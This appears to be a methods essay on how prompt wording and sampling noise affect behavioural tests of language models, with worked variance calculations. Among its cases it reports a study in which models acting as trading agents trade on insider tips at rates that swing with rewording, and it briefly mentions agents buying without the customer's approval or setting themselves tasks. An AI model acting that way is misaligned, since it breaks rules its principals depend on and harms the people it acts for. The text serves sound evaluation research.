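Paraphrases written by a model are not always valid. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write about 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions. One team member checked them all and judged 90% valid on one benchmark and 84% on a harder one. A second annotator checked 375 of them and agreed with the first on 95% for the easier benchmark and 92% for the harder one. On the harder benchmark, however, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.49.

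Mizrahi and colleagues found that removing faulty paraphrases hardly changed the ranking of the models they tested, and concluded that manual checks may be unnecessary. That conclusion applies to averages over more than a hundred paraphrases. In a behavioral test with ten, a single paraphrase that weakens the rule could produce the highest exception rate in the study.

#### Software

A language model can check many more pairs of original and reworded prompts than people can. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of choices such as whether to shelter a dog or a watercolor from the rain first, used Gemini 3.8 Flash to reword 285 prompts, with instructions to keep the facts, the numbers and the order of the options, and to add no hazards or moral rules. Two other models then judged each pair independently, and the researchers inspected 50 paraphrases and found no change of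 meaning. The judges should not include the model under test. If that model treats "do not" and "avoid" as equivalent when it answers customers, it will probably do the same as a judge.

Another automatic method turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how similar the lists are. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, used it to choose synonyms for medical terms. One example replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it. Related words can have similar embeddings without meaning the same thing, so this method is better at finding paraphrases that change the topic than ones that weaken a rule.

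Back-translation is a way to check whether a paraphrase keeps the original's meaning. A translator who has not seen the original translates the paraphrase into, say, Spanish, and another translates it back into English. If the result says "try not to" where the original said "do not", the paraphrase has probably weakened the rule. But translators may also smooth out a real difference or introduce a new one, so a mismatch is a reason to recheck the paraphrase, and a match is only weak evidence that it is equivalent to the original.

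All these checks have to be independent of the model's behavior in the test. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) makes this a condition for claiming that incidental wording changed a moral verdict.

### The Aithos insider-trading study

Aithos, a foundation that studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, found very large wording effects in its blog post *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*. It used a scenario from Scheurer and colleagues' 2024 study of deception, in which the model acts as a trading agent whose company faces bankruptcy. A colleague passes on a tip about a coming merger and mentions that management would be unhappy if anyone discovered trading on inside information. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the model trades on the tip anyway.

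Aithos compared 36 formulations of this scenario. Some changed only a name, such as the agent's, the manager's or the company's. Others changed the punctuation and formatting, the sentence structure and wording, or the entire text. Aithos tested seven models with 300 trials per perturbation, at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95.

For Llama-3.3-70B, the name of the company that employs the agent was enough to change the result:

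| Company name | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |
| WhiteStone Inc | 77.3% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |

With 300 trials, each of these rates has a standard error of less than 3 points, so chance can't explain a gap of 45 points. Across all formulations, the difference between Llama's highest and lowest rates was 88.7 points. DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B were also unstable. Three of the four unstable models went from no violations under one formulation to rates between 70% and 88% under another. Changes to the overall wording usually had larger effects than changes of name or format.

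GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to trade on the tip throughout. Aithos cautions that this doesn't show that they are robust in general. In this scenario, the models may be far from the point where rewording would change their behavior, and they could still be sensitive to wording in a scenario where they sometimes break the rule.

#### Were the formulations equivalent?

A trader has no reason to find insider trading more acceptable at Phoenix Asset Management than at Meridian Partners, so the results for company names are good evidence that wording affects behavior. The full rewrites are harder to judge. In the one example Aithos published, a stock that "will skyrocket" becomes one that "should jump significantly", the loss so far grows from 7% to 8%, and the announcement now comes "tomorrow". These changes make the tip less certain and more urgent, and a human trader might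 respond to both differences. Aithos keeps the other texts private to keep them out of training data, but offers to share them on request.

The post also doesn't explain how Aithos decided that a response was a violation. Hua and colleagues showed that rigid scoring can create large differences between prompts in accuracy tests. A full rewrite of the scenario could similarly affect how a model reports its trades, though a new company name is much less likely to.

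#### Why the original gave higher rates

All four unstable models broke the law more often under the published scenario than on average across the formulations. Aithos had expected the opposite, since safety training might have covered a well-known test. It suggests that the original may contain subtle cues that push models toward insider trading, and that the rewordings removed them. Its other possible explanation is that later models were trained on the paper and learned to imitate the behavior it describes, even though the text is marked for exclusion from training data.

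Selection is another possible cause. If researchers adjust a scenario until it produces the behavior they want to study, most rewordings will produce less of it. Mizrahi and colleagues found a similar pattern in accuracy tests. They compared a benchmark's original instructions with paraphrases on four OpenAI models, and the original instructions scored above the estimated average in 72.5% of cases. None of this shows which explanation is right for the insider-trading scenario.

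The study is a foundation's own post about one scenario, and the models it tested date from 2025 or earlier. It shows that a rate can move by 88.7 points, but it is weak evidence of the typical change.

### Wording effects in tests from 2026

The following studies all reword tests of behavior or judgment, though none repeats the insider-trading scenario. The effects of rewording range from undetectable to tens of points.

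#### Moral verdicts and clinical choices

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva distinguish surface edits from changes of perspective. A surface edit removes a sentence, changes a trivial detail or adds an irrelevant one. A change of perspective retells the post in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual vocabulary. The table shows how often each kind of edit changed a verdict, and how often three runs of the unchanged post failed to agree:

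| Model | Surface edits | Change of perspective | Three runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits changed verdicts little more often than ordinary noise did, but the columns measure different things. The rate for edits counts how often one new verdict differed from the majority of three earlier ones, while the last column counts posts where any of the three verdicts differed. If only two verdicts were possible, one new run of the unchanged text would differ from the majority a third to two thirds as often as three runs disagree. For GPT-4.1 that would be 1.3% to 2.6%, well below the 7.3% for surface edits. By this calculation, only DeepSeek's rate for surface edits is within the noise. The calculation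 is approximate because the test allowed five verdicts.

Changing a scenario's perspective has an effect clearly larger than the noise, but it is doubtful that the two versions are equivalent. A story in the third person no longer comes from someone asking about their own conduct, and a reader could reasonably take that into account.

The position of the instructions mattered about as much. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved identical instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, 22.5% of verdicts on the same 100 posts changed. A tester who compares paraphrases should therefore keep the instructions in the same part of the prompt.

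Carefully controlled paraphrases had smaller effects. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), models chose between two options in clinical cases. The researchers reworded the phrases that expressed a value, changing between 20% and 100% of the words, and ran each version ten times at a temperature of 1. On average, fewer than 9% of choices differed from the usual one, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. The difference was not statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that rewording had no effect. The share of differing choices rose sharply when the researchers reversed the ethical meaning of the case, so the test could detect a change that mattered.

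*When Protection Overrides Consequences* also found no reliable shift in four models when it used its checked paraphrases. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), models played the participants in studies of human behavior, and scores differed by up to 13.3 points across three wordings of the prompt.

#### Agents

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave agents the files of a public service, such as a hospital's staffing plans, without a clear task. They then reworded the instructions for two small models and ran each version ten times in each of four scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B produced something or set itself a task in 17 of 40 runs when the prompt was "No task has been assigned to you", and in 32 of 40 when it was "There is currently no task for you to complete". The second wording gave the higher count in all four scenarios.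 The two sentences differ slightly in meaning, however, because the first allows for work that nobody has assigned.

Such gaps need caution because the rate can also shift when the prompt is unchanged. Under "Do what you want", Llama produced something in 53% of 15 runs in one scenario. When Kozachek and Srivastava reran the prompt with the same seeds, the rate was 100%. The two results are about three standard errors apart, so something other than the random draw may have changed in between, perhaps the provider's servers. Two paraphrases of this prompt had given rates of 80% and 100% in that scenario, which looked like a wording effect until the original also reached 100%. Alternating between wordings guards against mistaking such a shift for a wording effect, as it does for the nurse and landlord prompts.

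#### Do wording effects cancel within a pair?

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, tested 16 models as shopping agents that decide whether to buy a product without asking the customer first. They wrote matched cases that differed, for example, in whether they included enough information about the product. They also prepared 24 paraphrases of the agent's instruction and eight edits to irrelevant details such as the order of clauses.

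Shimizu and colleagues ranked the models by how often they bought on weak evidence. The median Kendall's tau between the original ranking and the ranking under a paraphrase was 0.82, so about 91% of model pairs kept their order. The effect of better product information also kept its direction under every wording. Shimizu and colleagues argue that the results are robust because of the paired design, in which a change of wording shifts both members of a pair and cancels in the difference.

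A paraphrase leaves the difference between two rates unchanged only if it moves both by the same number of points. Suppose the model makes an exception for 50% of landlords and 90% of nurses, and a paraphrase raises the score of the exception token by 1 in both prompts. The rates rise to 73% and 96%, and the difference shrinks from 40 points to 23. The model still favors nurses, but by an amount that depends on the wording. If the paraphrase affects the two prompts differently, even the direction of the difference can change.

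### Fixed, averaged or worst-case wording

Mizrahi and colleagues argued early on for testing models with many wordings instead of one. They ran 20 models on 39 tasks, using more than a hundred paraphrases of the instruction for most tasks. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's accuracy by an average of 28 points and raised a larger version's by 46. The models are old and mostly small, and much of the scoring relied on exact matches, so Hua and colleagues' objection applies here too.

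Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the purpose of a test should determine how testers combine results from different wordings. They recommend using the score under the best wording for a product with one fixed prompt, and the average across wordings for a general statement about a model. A behavioral test may have no best result, so the tester has to say which behavior would do harm before calling any wording best or worst.

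#### One fixed wording

A test that uses one wording of a scenario supports a claim about how the model behaves with that wording, which is enough for a business that uses one fixed prompt. The business can also use the same test to compare two versions of the model.

Two testers could choose equally reasonable texts and report very different violation rates. With Llama-3.3-70B, a tester who named the company Meridian Partners would have reported 43% violations, and one who named it Phoenix Asset Management would have reported 88%.

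A tester who tries several wordings and keeps the one with the highest observed rate tends to overestimate that wording's true rate. If 20 wordings all have a true exception rate of 50% and she samples each ten times, the highest observed rate will average about 79% by chance alone. She needs fresh samples to estimate the rate for the wording she selects, as Mizrahi and colleagues also advise.

In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how often noise changes which prompt ranks best. They tested 20 prompts on three small models, using five random subsets of questions from each of two benchmarks. For Mistral 7B on school mathematics problems, with 200 questions per subset, the rankings from different subsets had an average correlation of 0.88, but only 20% of the pairs of subsets had the same top prompt. Weak prompts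 consistently ranked low, while the good ones scored too close together to rank reliably.

Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which penalizes prompts whose scores vary:

lower bound = mean score − z × (standard deviation of the scores / √K)

K is the number of subsets, and z sets the size of the penalty. With z = 1, a prompt that averages 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points over four subsets scores 65%. It ranks below a prompt that averages 68% with a standard deviation of 2 points, which scores 67%. On subsets not used to choose the prompt, the lower bound led to higher accuracy than the plain mean in six of 18 combinations of model, benchmark and subset size, lower accuracy in four and the same accuracy in eight. The method takes little compute, but these results don't show a consistent gain.

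#### An average over many wordings

An average supports a claim about a model's typical behavior across a stated set of wordings. The cost grows with the number of wordings, and Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, designed a method called PromptEval to reduce it. The method uses a grid with one row per wording and one column per question:

1. Test a small share of the cells, spread evenly so that every wording and every question gets about the same number of tests.
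2. Give each wording a number a for how much it helps the model and each question a number b for its difficulty. Choose the values that best fit the observed answers under the formula p(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).
3. Use the formula to estimate the untested cells. A wording with a = 1 and a question with b = 0, for example, give a probability of 0.73.
4. Average each row to estimate the score for that wording, then sort the scores.

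PromptEval accurately estimated how scores varied across 100 wordings of the MMLU knowledge test, using about twice as many evaluations as testing a single wording. Polo and colleagues interpret the median score across wordings as typical performance, the 5% quantile as what a user unskilled at writing prompts might get, and the 95% quantile as what an expert could achieve.

For a behavioral test, scenarios would replace the questions, and "makes an exception" would replace "correct". The refund test has only one scenario, so the method could not use results from other scenarios to fill the gaps. The basic formula also assumes that a wording which raises the exception rate in one scenario raises it in all of them. That assumption is only an approximation, because Polo and colleagues found that for most models the best templates differed between subjects.

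An average over wordings depends on which wordings the tester includes. No natural list of all paraphrases exists, and a set written by a language model may not resemble what customers or developers write. An average can also hide large differences. The mean violation rate over the four company names is 65.4%, but the rate for each name was more than 11 points from that mean. Testers who report an average should also report the rate for each wording.

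#### The worst wording

The worst result supports the claim that at least one wording of the scenario leads the model to break the rule that often. This matters when users choose their own words, especially if some will try many versions until one works. An average would hide a single wording under which the model almost always breaks the rule.

A worst-case figure, like the spread between the best and worst formats, grows with the number of wordings tested and with sampling noise. One faulty paraphrase can also determine the result. Search methods such as FormatSpread find extreme wordings with less computation, but they don't check whether a paraphrase is equivalent to the original.

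The tester can deal with part of this by rerunning the worst wording with fresh samples and having new raters check its meaning. She can also report a quantile, such as the exception rate that 95% of the wordings stay below, which depends less on the size of the set. But Polo and colleagues found that extreme quantiles are hard to estimate and need more tests than the median.

An average over checked paraphrases is the best main result for the claim that a model favors nurses over landlords, because the claim is about the model's general tendency. Each paraphrase has to appear in both the nurse prompt and the landlord prompt, so that the occupation is the only difference within a pair. If a shop needs to know whether a customer could persuade the model to break its refund rule, the result for the worst wording is more useful.

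## Separating sampling noise from the effects of wording and scenario

A tester who averages over ten paraphrases will measure ten different rates. Some of the differences are due to the wordings and some to chance, because each rate comes from a limited number of samples. She has to separate the two before she can put an error bar on the average or claim that the wording matters.

### The law of total variance

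Suppose the tester picks a wording at random, collects one response to it, and labels the response 1 for an exception or 0 for a refusal. The label could have been different because she might have picked another wording, or because the same wording might have produced another response. The law of total variance splits the variance of the label into these two parts. It equals the average variance within a wording plus the variance of the averages between wordings:

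Var(Y) = E[ Var(Y | wording) ] + Var( E[Y | wording] )

Y is the label, E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "for a given wording". With labels of 0 and 1, the average for a wording is its behavior rate p, and the variance around that average is p(1 − p). The law then becomes:

Var(Y) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The first term is sampling noise and the second is wording variance. Suppose the shop's model makes an exception 30% of the time under one wording and 70% under another. The variance within each wording is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Both rates lie 0.2 from their average of 0.5, so the wording variance is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25.

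A model that makes an exception 50% of the time under both wordings also has a total variance of 0.25, and all of it is sampling noise. The tester therefore can't detect a wording effect from a pooled list of labels, and has to record which wording produced each response.

A large effect can also account for a small share of the variance. In the example, wording moves the rate by 40 points but accounts for only 16% of the total variance.

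### Scenarios, wordings and samples

The same split works with another level added. Each label is the sum of an overall rate, an effect of the scenario, an effect of the wording within that scenario, and a random deviation of the single response. If the tester draws S scenarios, writes W wordings of each and collects K samples of each wording, the variance of the overall average is:

Var(mean) = σ²(scenario)/S + σ²(wording)/(SW) + σ²(sample)/(SWK)

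Each σ² is the variance at one level. Averaging divides it by the number of independent draws at that level, which is S for scenarios, SW for wordings and SWK for responses. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these three terms.

More samples per wording shrink only the last term. More wordings per scenario shrink the last two, and more scenarios shrink all three. For a numerical example, suppose that the overall rate is 50% and that rates have a standard deviation of 15 points between scenarios and 10 points between wordings of one scenario. The sampling variance is then 0.25 − 0.0225 − 0.01 = 0.2175. These five designs all use 1,000 responses:

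| Scenarios | Wordings of each | Samples of each wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 18.1 points |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 15.4 points |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 5.9 points |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 points |

The simple formula √(p(1 − p)/n) is correct only for the last design, in which every response comes from its own scenario.

The terms that belong in the formula depend on the claim. The refund test has one scenario, so it can't measure how much rates differ between scenarios. If the tester limits her claim to late refund requests of this kind, she can drop the scenario term, and ten wordings with 100 samples each give a standard error of 3.5 points. If she limits it to one exact prompt, only the sampling term remains.

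The formula also assumes that each scenario has its own independently written wordings. But testers often use the same templates in every scenario. If a template makes the model lenient in all of them, adding scenarios doesn't reduce the resulting error. Messing handles this case by splitting the wording term in two. With V shared templates and N scenarios, he divides the variance of the templates' general effects by V and the variance of their scenario-specific effects by NV.

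### Why the spread between best and worst wording misleads

Sampling noise produces a spread between the best and worst wording even when the wordings make no difference. Suppose ten wordings all have a true rate of 50% and the tester samples each 50 times. Each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.25/50), or 7.1 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten independent values from a bell curve lie 3.08 standard deviations apart on average, so the expected spread is 3.08 × 7.1, or about 22 points.

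The table gives the expected spread for other designs in which every wording has a true rate of 50%:

| Samples per wording | 4 wordings | 10 wordings | 100 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 points | 48 points | 75 points |
| 50 | 15 points | 22 points | 35 points |
| 300 | 6 points | 9 points | 14 points |

The false spread shrinks with more samples per wording but grows with more wordings, so testing more wordings makes the apparent effect of wording larger even when there is none. Subtracting the expected noise spread from the observed spread doesn't fix this, because independent sources of variation add as variances. If the wordings differ greatly, noise adds much less to the spread than it would produce alone, so subtraction removes too much.

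Sampling noise explains little of the 70- to 88-point spreads in the insider-trading study by Aithos. With 36 formulations and 300 trials of each, noise alone would produce a spread of at most about 12 points.

### Estimating wording variance from four company names

The standard deviation of the rates across wordings is a better summary, because its expected size doesn't grow with the number of wordings and the tester can remove the sampling noise from it. For example, Aithos tried four company names with Llama-3.3-70B, with 300 trials each, and found violation rates of 77.3%, 53.0%, 43.0% and 88.3%.

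1. Average the rates. The result is 65.4%.
2. Calculate the variance of the four rates. They differ from the average by 11.9, −12.4, −22.4 and 22.9 points. The squares add up to 1,321.5, and dividing by three gives 440.5 squared points. (Dividing by three instead of four corrects for measuring the differences from the sample's own average.)
3. Calculate the sampling variance of each rate with p(1 − p)/300. The results are 5.8, 8.3, 8.2 and 3.4 squared points, with an average of 6.4.
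4. Subtract the sampling variance from the variance of the rates: 440.5 − 6.4 = 434.1.
5. Take the square root. The wording standard deviation is 20.8, or about 21 points.

If all four names had a true rate of 65.4%, the expected spread would be about 6 points, but the observed spread was 45. Aithos also ran the original scenario six times with 300 trials each, and the rates varied far less between those runs than between formulations. The repeated runs add useful evidence because they can reveal changes on the server that the formula for sampling variance leaves out.

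Removing sampling noise lowers the standard deviation only from 21.0 to 20.8 points, so noise hardly matters here. But with ten trials per name, the average sampling variance would have been 193 squared points, nearly a third of the expected variance of the measured rates.

Four names are too few to estimate the wording standard deviation well. If rates across names follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 78 points. Rates between 0% and 100% can't have a true standard deviation above 50 points, so the interval gives no useful upper limit. With ten names and the same observed variation, the interval would be about 14 to 38 points. The estimate also applies only to names like those Aithos chose, and rates may vary more or less across paraphrases of the whole scenario.

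#### When the estimate is negative

Suppose four wordings have measured rates of 46%, 50%, 52% and 56%, with 50 samples each. The variance of the rates is 17 squared points, but the sampling variance is about 50, so subtracting it gives an estimate of −33 for the true variance. A true variance can't be negative. The estimate is negative because the measured rates happened to differ less than they usually would by chance alone.

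Negative estimates are common when wording has little effect. With ten wordings that share one true rate, slightly more than half of all tests produce one. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, sets these estimates to zero and identifies them in the results, because they show that the design couldn't separate an effect from noise, not that there was no effect. When estimates are averaged over several scenarios, negative values should be kept until after averaging. Setting them to zero first reduces the errors that are too low but not those that are too high, so the average comes out too large.

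#### Shares of variance depend on what varies

The company name accounts for about 18% of the variance in single responses from Llama, but more than 98% of the variance in rates each based on 300 responses, because averaging removes most of the sampling noise and none of the name effect. Researchers publish both kinds of percentage, so a share of variance means little unless they state whether it refers to single responses or to averages.

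### Prompts that change the task

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured shares of variance for single responses. The study asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 responses for each combination of model and prompt. Software counted the ideas and rated their originality from 1 to 5. Of the 12,000 responses, 130 have no originality score because the scoring service timed out.

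| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated responses to one prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The interaction is the part of the variance that arises because a prompt affects some models more than others. For the number of ideas, 10.8% is the remainder after subtracting the other three shares. Differences among repeated responses from the same model to the same prompt accounted for between a tenth and a third of the variance. Haase and colleagues note that this component may also include effects of server load and model version changes.

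Half of the prompts change the task, so the 36.4% does not measure wording variance. One tells the model that it is "the most creative person on the planet". Another tells it to avoid generic ideas, which is a direct request for higher originality. Only the baseline and four minor variations nearly qualify as different wordings of one scenario. The four variations rephrase the request, ban titles and colons, reorder the information or add typing errors.

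The published averages allow a rough separate estimate for these five prompts. The variance of their average originality scores is about a seventh of the variance across all ten prompts. The five averages have a standard deviation of about 0.07 on the five-point scale, compared with about 0.09 for repeated responses to one prompt. Among near-equivalent prompts, random sampling therefore changed a single response's score at least as much as the choice of prompt did. Each originality score is an average over all the ideas in a response, which reduces the noise. A yes-or-no label has no such averaging, so sampling noise probably accounts for a larger share of the variance in a test like the refund example.

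#### Tones and personas in a values survey

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from international values surveys to 12 models. The questions ask, for example, how justifiable abortion is or how proud the respondent is of their nationality. For each model and question they calculated the standard deviation of the answers over ten seeds with one prompt, and over 30 prompt variants. They compared these with the standard deviation between models:

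noise-to-signal ratio = (σ(seed) + σ(prompt)) / σ(between models)

The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42%). Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that a model's apparent cultural position is often indistinguishable from noise.

This is wording variance only to the extent that the 30 variants, which combine ten personas with three tones, mean the same thing. Most of the personas differ only slightly, such as "a typical person" and "a typical individual". But a model told to answer as "an average human being" has to represent the population, while one told to answer as "an individual" can answer as anyone. "A world citizen" suggests an outlook that bears directly on the question about national pride.

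The tones differ more. Prompts in the standard tone only introduce a survey question. Friendly prompts often include a request for honest or genuine views, and combative prompts include a request for a direct, frank or decisive answer. A person told to be decisive might reasonably move from the middle of a ten-point scale toward one end, and a request for candor might change someone's answer to a question about abortion. Because the tones change the instructions, the paper's largest shift between tones (2.4 units on a map where countries lie similar distances apart) is weak evidence of sensitivity to equivalent wordings. The nine standard-tone variants without the world citizen would give a cleaner estimate.

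Even when most prompt variants change a model's answer, the changes can be small. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10, 25 of 29 variants produced a different answer from the reference prompt, but the standard deviation across variants was only 1.23.

#### One faulty prompt can dominate

Messing's analysis of the MMLU knowledge test shows how much a faulty prompt can inflate the share of variance attributed to prompts. Across four prompts, the three models he tested scored between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompt-related effects together accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average. A fifth prompt lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many of the longer responses. Messing excluded this prompt because it changed the answer format. Had he included it and scored the cut-off responses as wrong, the prompt share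 would have risen to 70%.

He requires all variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. For the refund test, this rules out comparing a prompt that asks for a full reply to the customer with one that asks for "approve" or "deny", even if both describe the same case.

### Designs that leave noise in the wording estimate

A design with one response per wording can't separate the two sources of variation, because a different answer may come from the new wording or from a new draw. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, used such a design to measure how sensitive models are on eight benchmarks. They altered questions by adding typing errors, extra characters or personas, or by paraphrasing them, and applied the law of total variance to a table of right and wrong answers:

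Var(Y) = V(item) + V(prompt)

V(item) is the variance between the questions' average scores, and V(prompt) is the average variance between altered versions of the same question. V(prompt) made up about half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Romanou and colleagues state that V(prompt) is an upper limit, because with only one run per version it also includes sampling noise. For example, if a model answers half of the questions correctly with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, whatever the wording, then V(item) is 0.16 and V(prompt) is 0.09. The prompt appears to account for 36% of the variance although it has no effect. The real figures for Claude probably contain less noise, because it ran at temperature zero.

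The effects of their alterations also vary widely. The worst word-level change, such as typing errors or split words, lowered average accuracy on the multiple-choice tests by 6.5 to 9.4 points, depending on the model. Paraphrases lowered accuracy by about 1 point or less for most models, although GPT-5 lost 5.7. The combined share therefore doesn't suit a tester who only wants to know about paraphrases. The check that a change preserves meaning also doesn't carry over to behavioral tests. Romanou and colleagues accepted a change if it left the correct answer and the necessary information intact, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all crucial information. In the refund test, a typing error might pass that check and still suggest a hurried or upset customer.

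The same limit applies to larger designs. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient (2026)* crosses people, models, templates, formats and views, which gives 31 effects to estimate. With one observation for each combination, the interaction of all five factors can't be separated from random error. Taking two or more samples per wording solves this problem in the refund test, because the tester can then see how much responses to the same prompt vary.

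Nguyen and Ahmad collected repeated samples for only one of the 30 prompts. If another prompt puts the model closer to a tie between two answers, its sampling noise will be larger than the noise they measured. For the open models, they measured noise at temperature 1 and wording effects at temperature 0, so the two numbers describe different settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has no measured seed noise because they ran it at deterministic settings.

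Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio adds standard deviations, but when sources of variation are independent, their variances add instead. For GPT-4o's answers about happiness, the two standard deviations are 0.32 and 0.38, and the standard deviation between models is 0.59. Dividing the sum of the first two by the third gives a ratio of 1.19, which is above the threshold. Adding variances gives a combined standard deviation of √(0.32² + 0.38²) = 0.50 and a ratio of 0.84, which is below it. Nguyen and Ahmad chose to add standard deviations as a cautious upper limit. The ratio also applies to a single answer, so a combination that fails the threshold may still give a precise average over 30 prompts.

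#### Comparing the estimate with pure noise

Hung deals with leftover noise by calculating what the same analysis would find if the effect didn't exist. He asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. He measured their preferences in five ways, including forced choices and exchange rates, and repeated each measurement five times. He then compared how the models ordered the outcomes. Of the variance between models' orderings, 87.6% depended on the measurement method, and only 12.4% was common to all the methods.

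He ran the same calculation on artificial data in which the method had no effect. In 95% of those datasets, the share was below 36.5%. Noise alone can therefore produce a share that looks important, but 87.6% is far above that range. The result covers only five models, because three others, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers. The five methods also ask very different questions, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of paraphrasing a single question.

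A tester can make a similar comparison for the refund test. She pools all responses to the nurse prompts, assigns them to the wordings at random, and recalculates the wording variance. After 1,000 such shuffles, she can see how often chance alone gives a variance as large as the one she observed.

### Judge error as a further component

A judge's errors can be random, changing from one pass to the next, or consistent.

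The tester can measure the random part by having the judge label the same responses twice, without showing it the first labels. If the judge gives a response the label 1 with probability q, the variance of one label is q(1 − q), and two passes disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The judge's random variance is therefore half the disagreement rate. If 16 of 200 labels change, the disagreement rate is 8% and the variance is 0.04.

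She should not add this number to the sampling variance, which already contains it because she calculated p(1 − p) from the judge's labels, errors included. Relabeling shows how much of the sampling term comes from the judge and how much from the model. If the judge's part is large, averaging several labels per response will reduce it. Otherwise she gains more from collecting new responses.

Repeating a test with the same instructions can't reveal a consistent error caused by their wording, because the wording has the same effect each time. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges (2026)* makes this point about the instructions given to an LLM judge, and proposes having the judge label every response under several wordings. In simulations with 210 responses and three wordings, this design recovered the variance due to the instructions on average.

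The same approach works for the choice of judge. Suppose two judge models label the same 200 refund replies. The first marks an exception in 100 replies and the second in 84, a gap of 8 percentage points. They disagree on 24 replies. Only the first judge marks an exception in 20 of these, and only the second does in the other 4.

The variance of two numbers is half their squared difference, here 0.08²/2 = 0.0032. About 0.0003 of this is noise from disagreements over individual replies. The remaining 0.0029 corresponds to a standard deviation between judges of 5.4 points, compared with 3.5 points of sampling error for 200 replies at a rate of 50%. Two judges give only a very rough estimate, but the calculation shows why it matters which judge a tester uses. For an average over J judges, the variance formula gains a further term:

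σ²(judge)/J

Adding scenarios, wordings or samples doesn't shrink this term. Judges may also differ more on some replies than on others, and that part does shrink as the number of replies grows.

When three judges rated the 141 responses from a safety benchmark, Messing found that general differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, disagreements about particular responses for 16.7%, and differences in how the judging prompt's wording affected each judge for 12.4%. Together, these judge-related parts stayed between 68% and 83% of the variance when he left out any one judge. Using three judges and three judging prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

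Collecting more data can make a tester's error bars less trustworthy if she ignores judge variance. Messing simulated this with comparisons of chatbot answers, using the average over three judges and five judging prompts as the target. A 95% confidence interval based on one judge and one prompt was reasonably reliable with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, it contained the target only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around one judge's average.

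Judges can agree and still be wrong. Two models may both label "I'll see what I can do" as a promise of a refund, and relabeling with either one wouldn't reveal the mistake. To find shared mistakes, the tester has to label a random subset of the replies by hand, without seeing the models' labels, and compare the results.

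## The error of a paired difference

In the opening example, the model made an exception for the nurse in 7 of 10 responses and for the landlord in 4 of 10. Each rate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. To judge whether the 30-point gap could be due to chance, the tester needs the standard error of the gap.

### The variance of a difference

Let A and B be the two measured rates, and let a and b be their deviations from the averages that endless repeats of the test would give. The difference A − B deviates from its own average by a − b, and squaring this gives a² + b² − 2ab. On average, a² is the variance of A, b² is the variance of B, and ab is their covariance:

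Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive if the two rates tend to be too high or too low together, and zero if they vary independently. A positive covariance makes the difference more precise.

The ten nurse responses have no connection to the ten landlord responses, so the covariance is zero and the variances add. The standard error of the difference is √(0.7 × 0.3/10 + 0.4 × 0.6/10) = √0.045 = 0.21, or 21 points. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a z-score of 30/21, or about 1.4. If the two true rates were equal and z-scores followed a bell curve, a z-score at least this far from zero would occur about 16% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if this probability, the p-value, is below 5%, which requires a z-score of at least 1.96.

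Fisher's exact test doesn't rely on a bell curve, which is a crude approximation for ten responses. If occupation makes no difference, all 167,960 ways of distributing the 11 exceptions over the 20 responses are equally likely. The nurse gets seven or more exceptions in 31,060 of them, and the landlord does in another 31,060. The p-value is therefore 62,120/167,960, or 37%.

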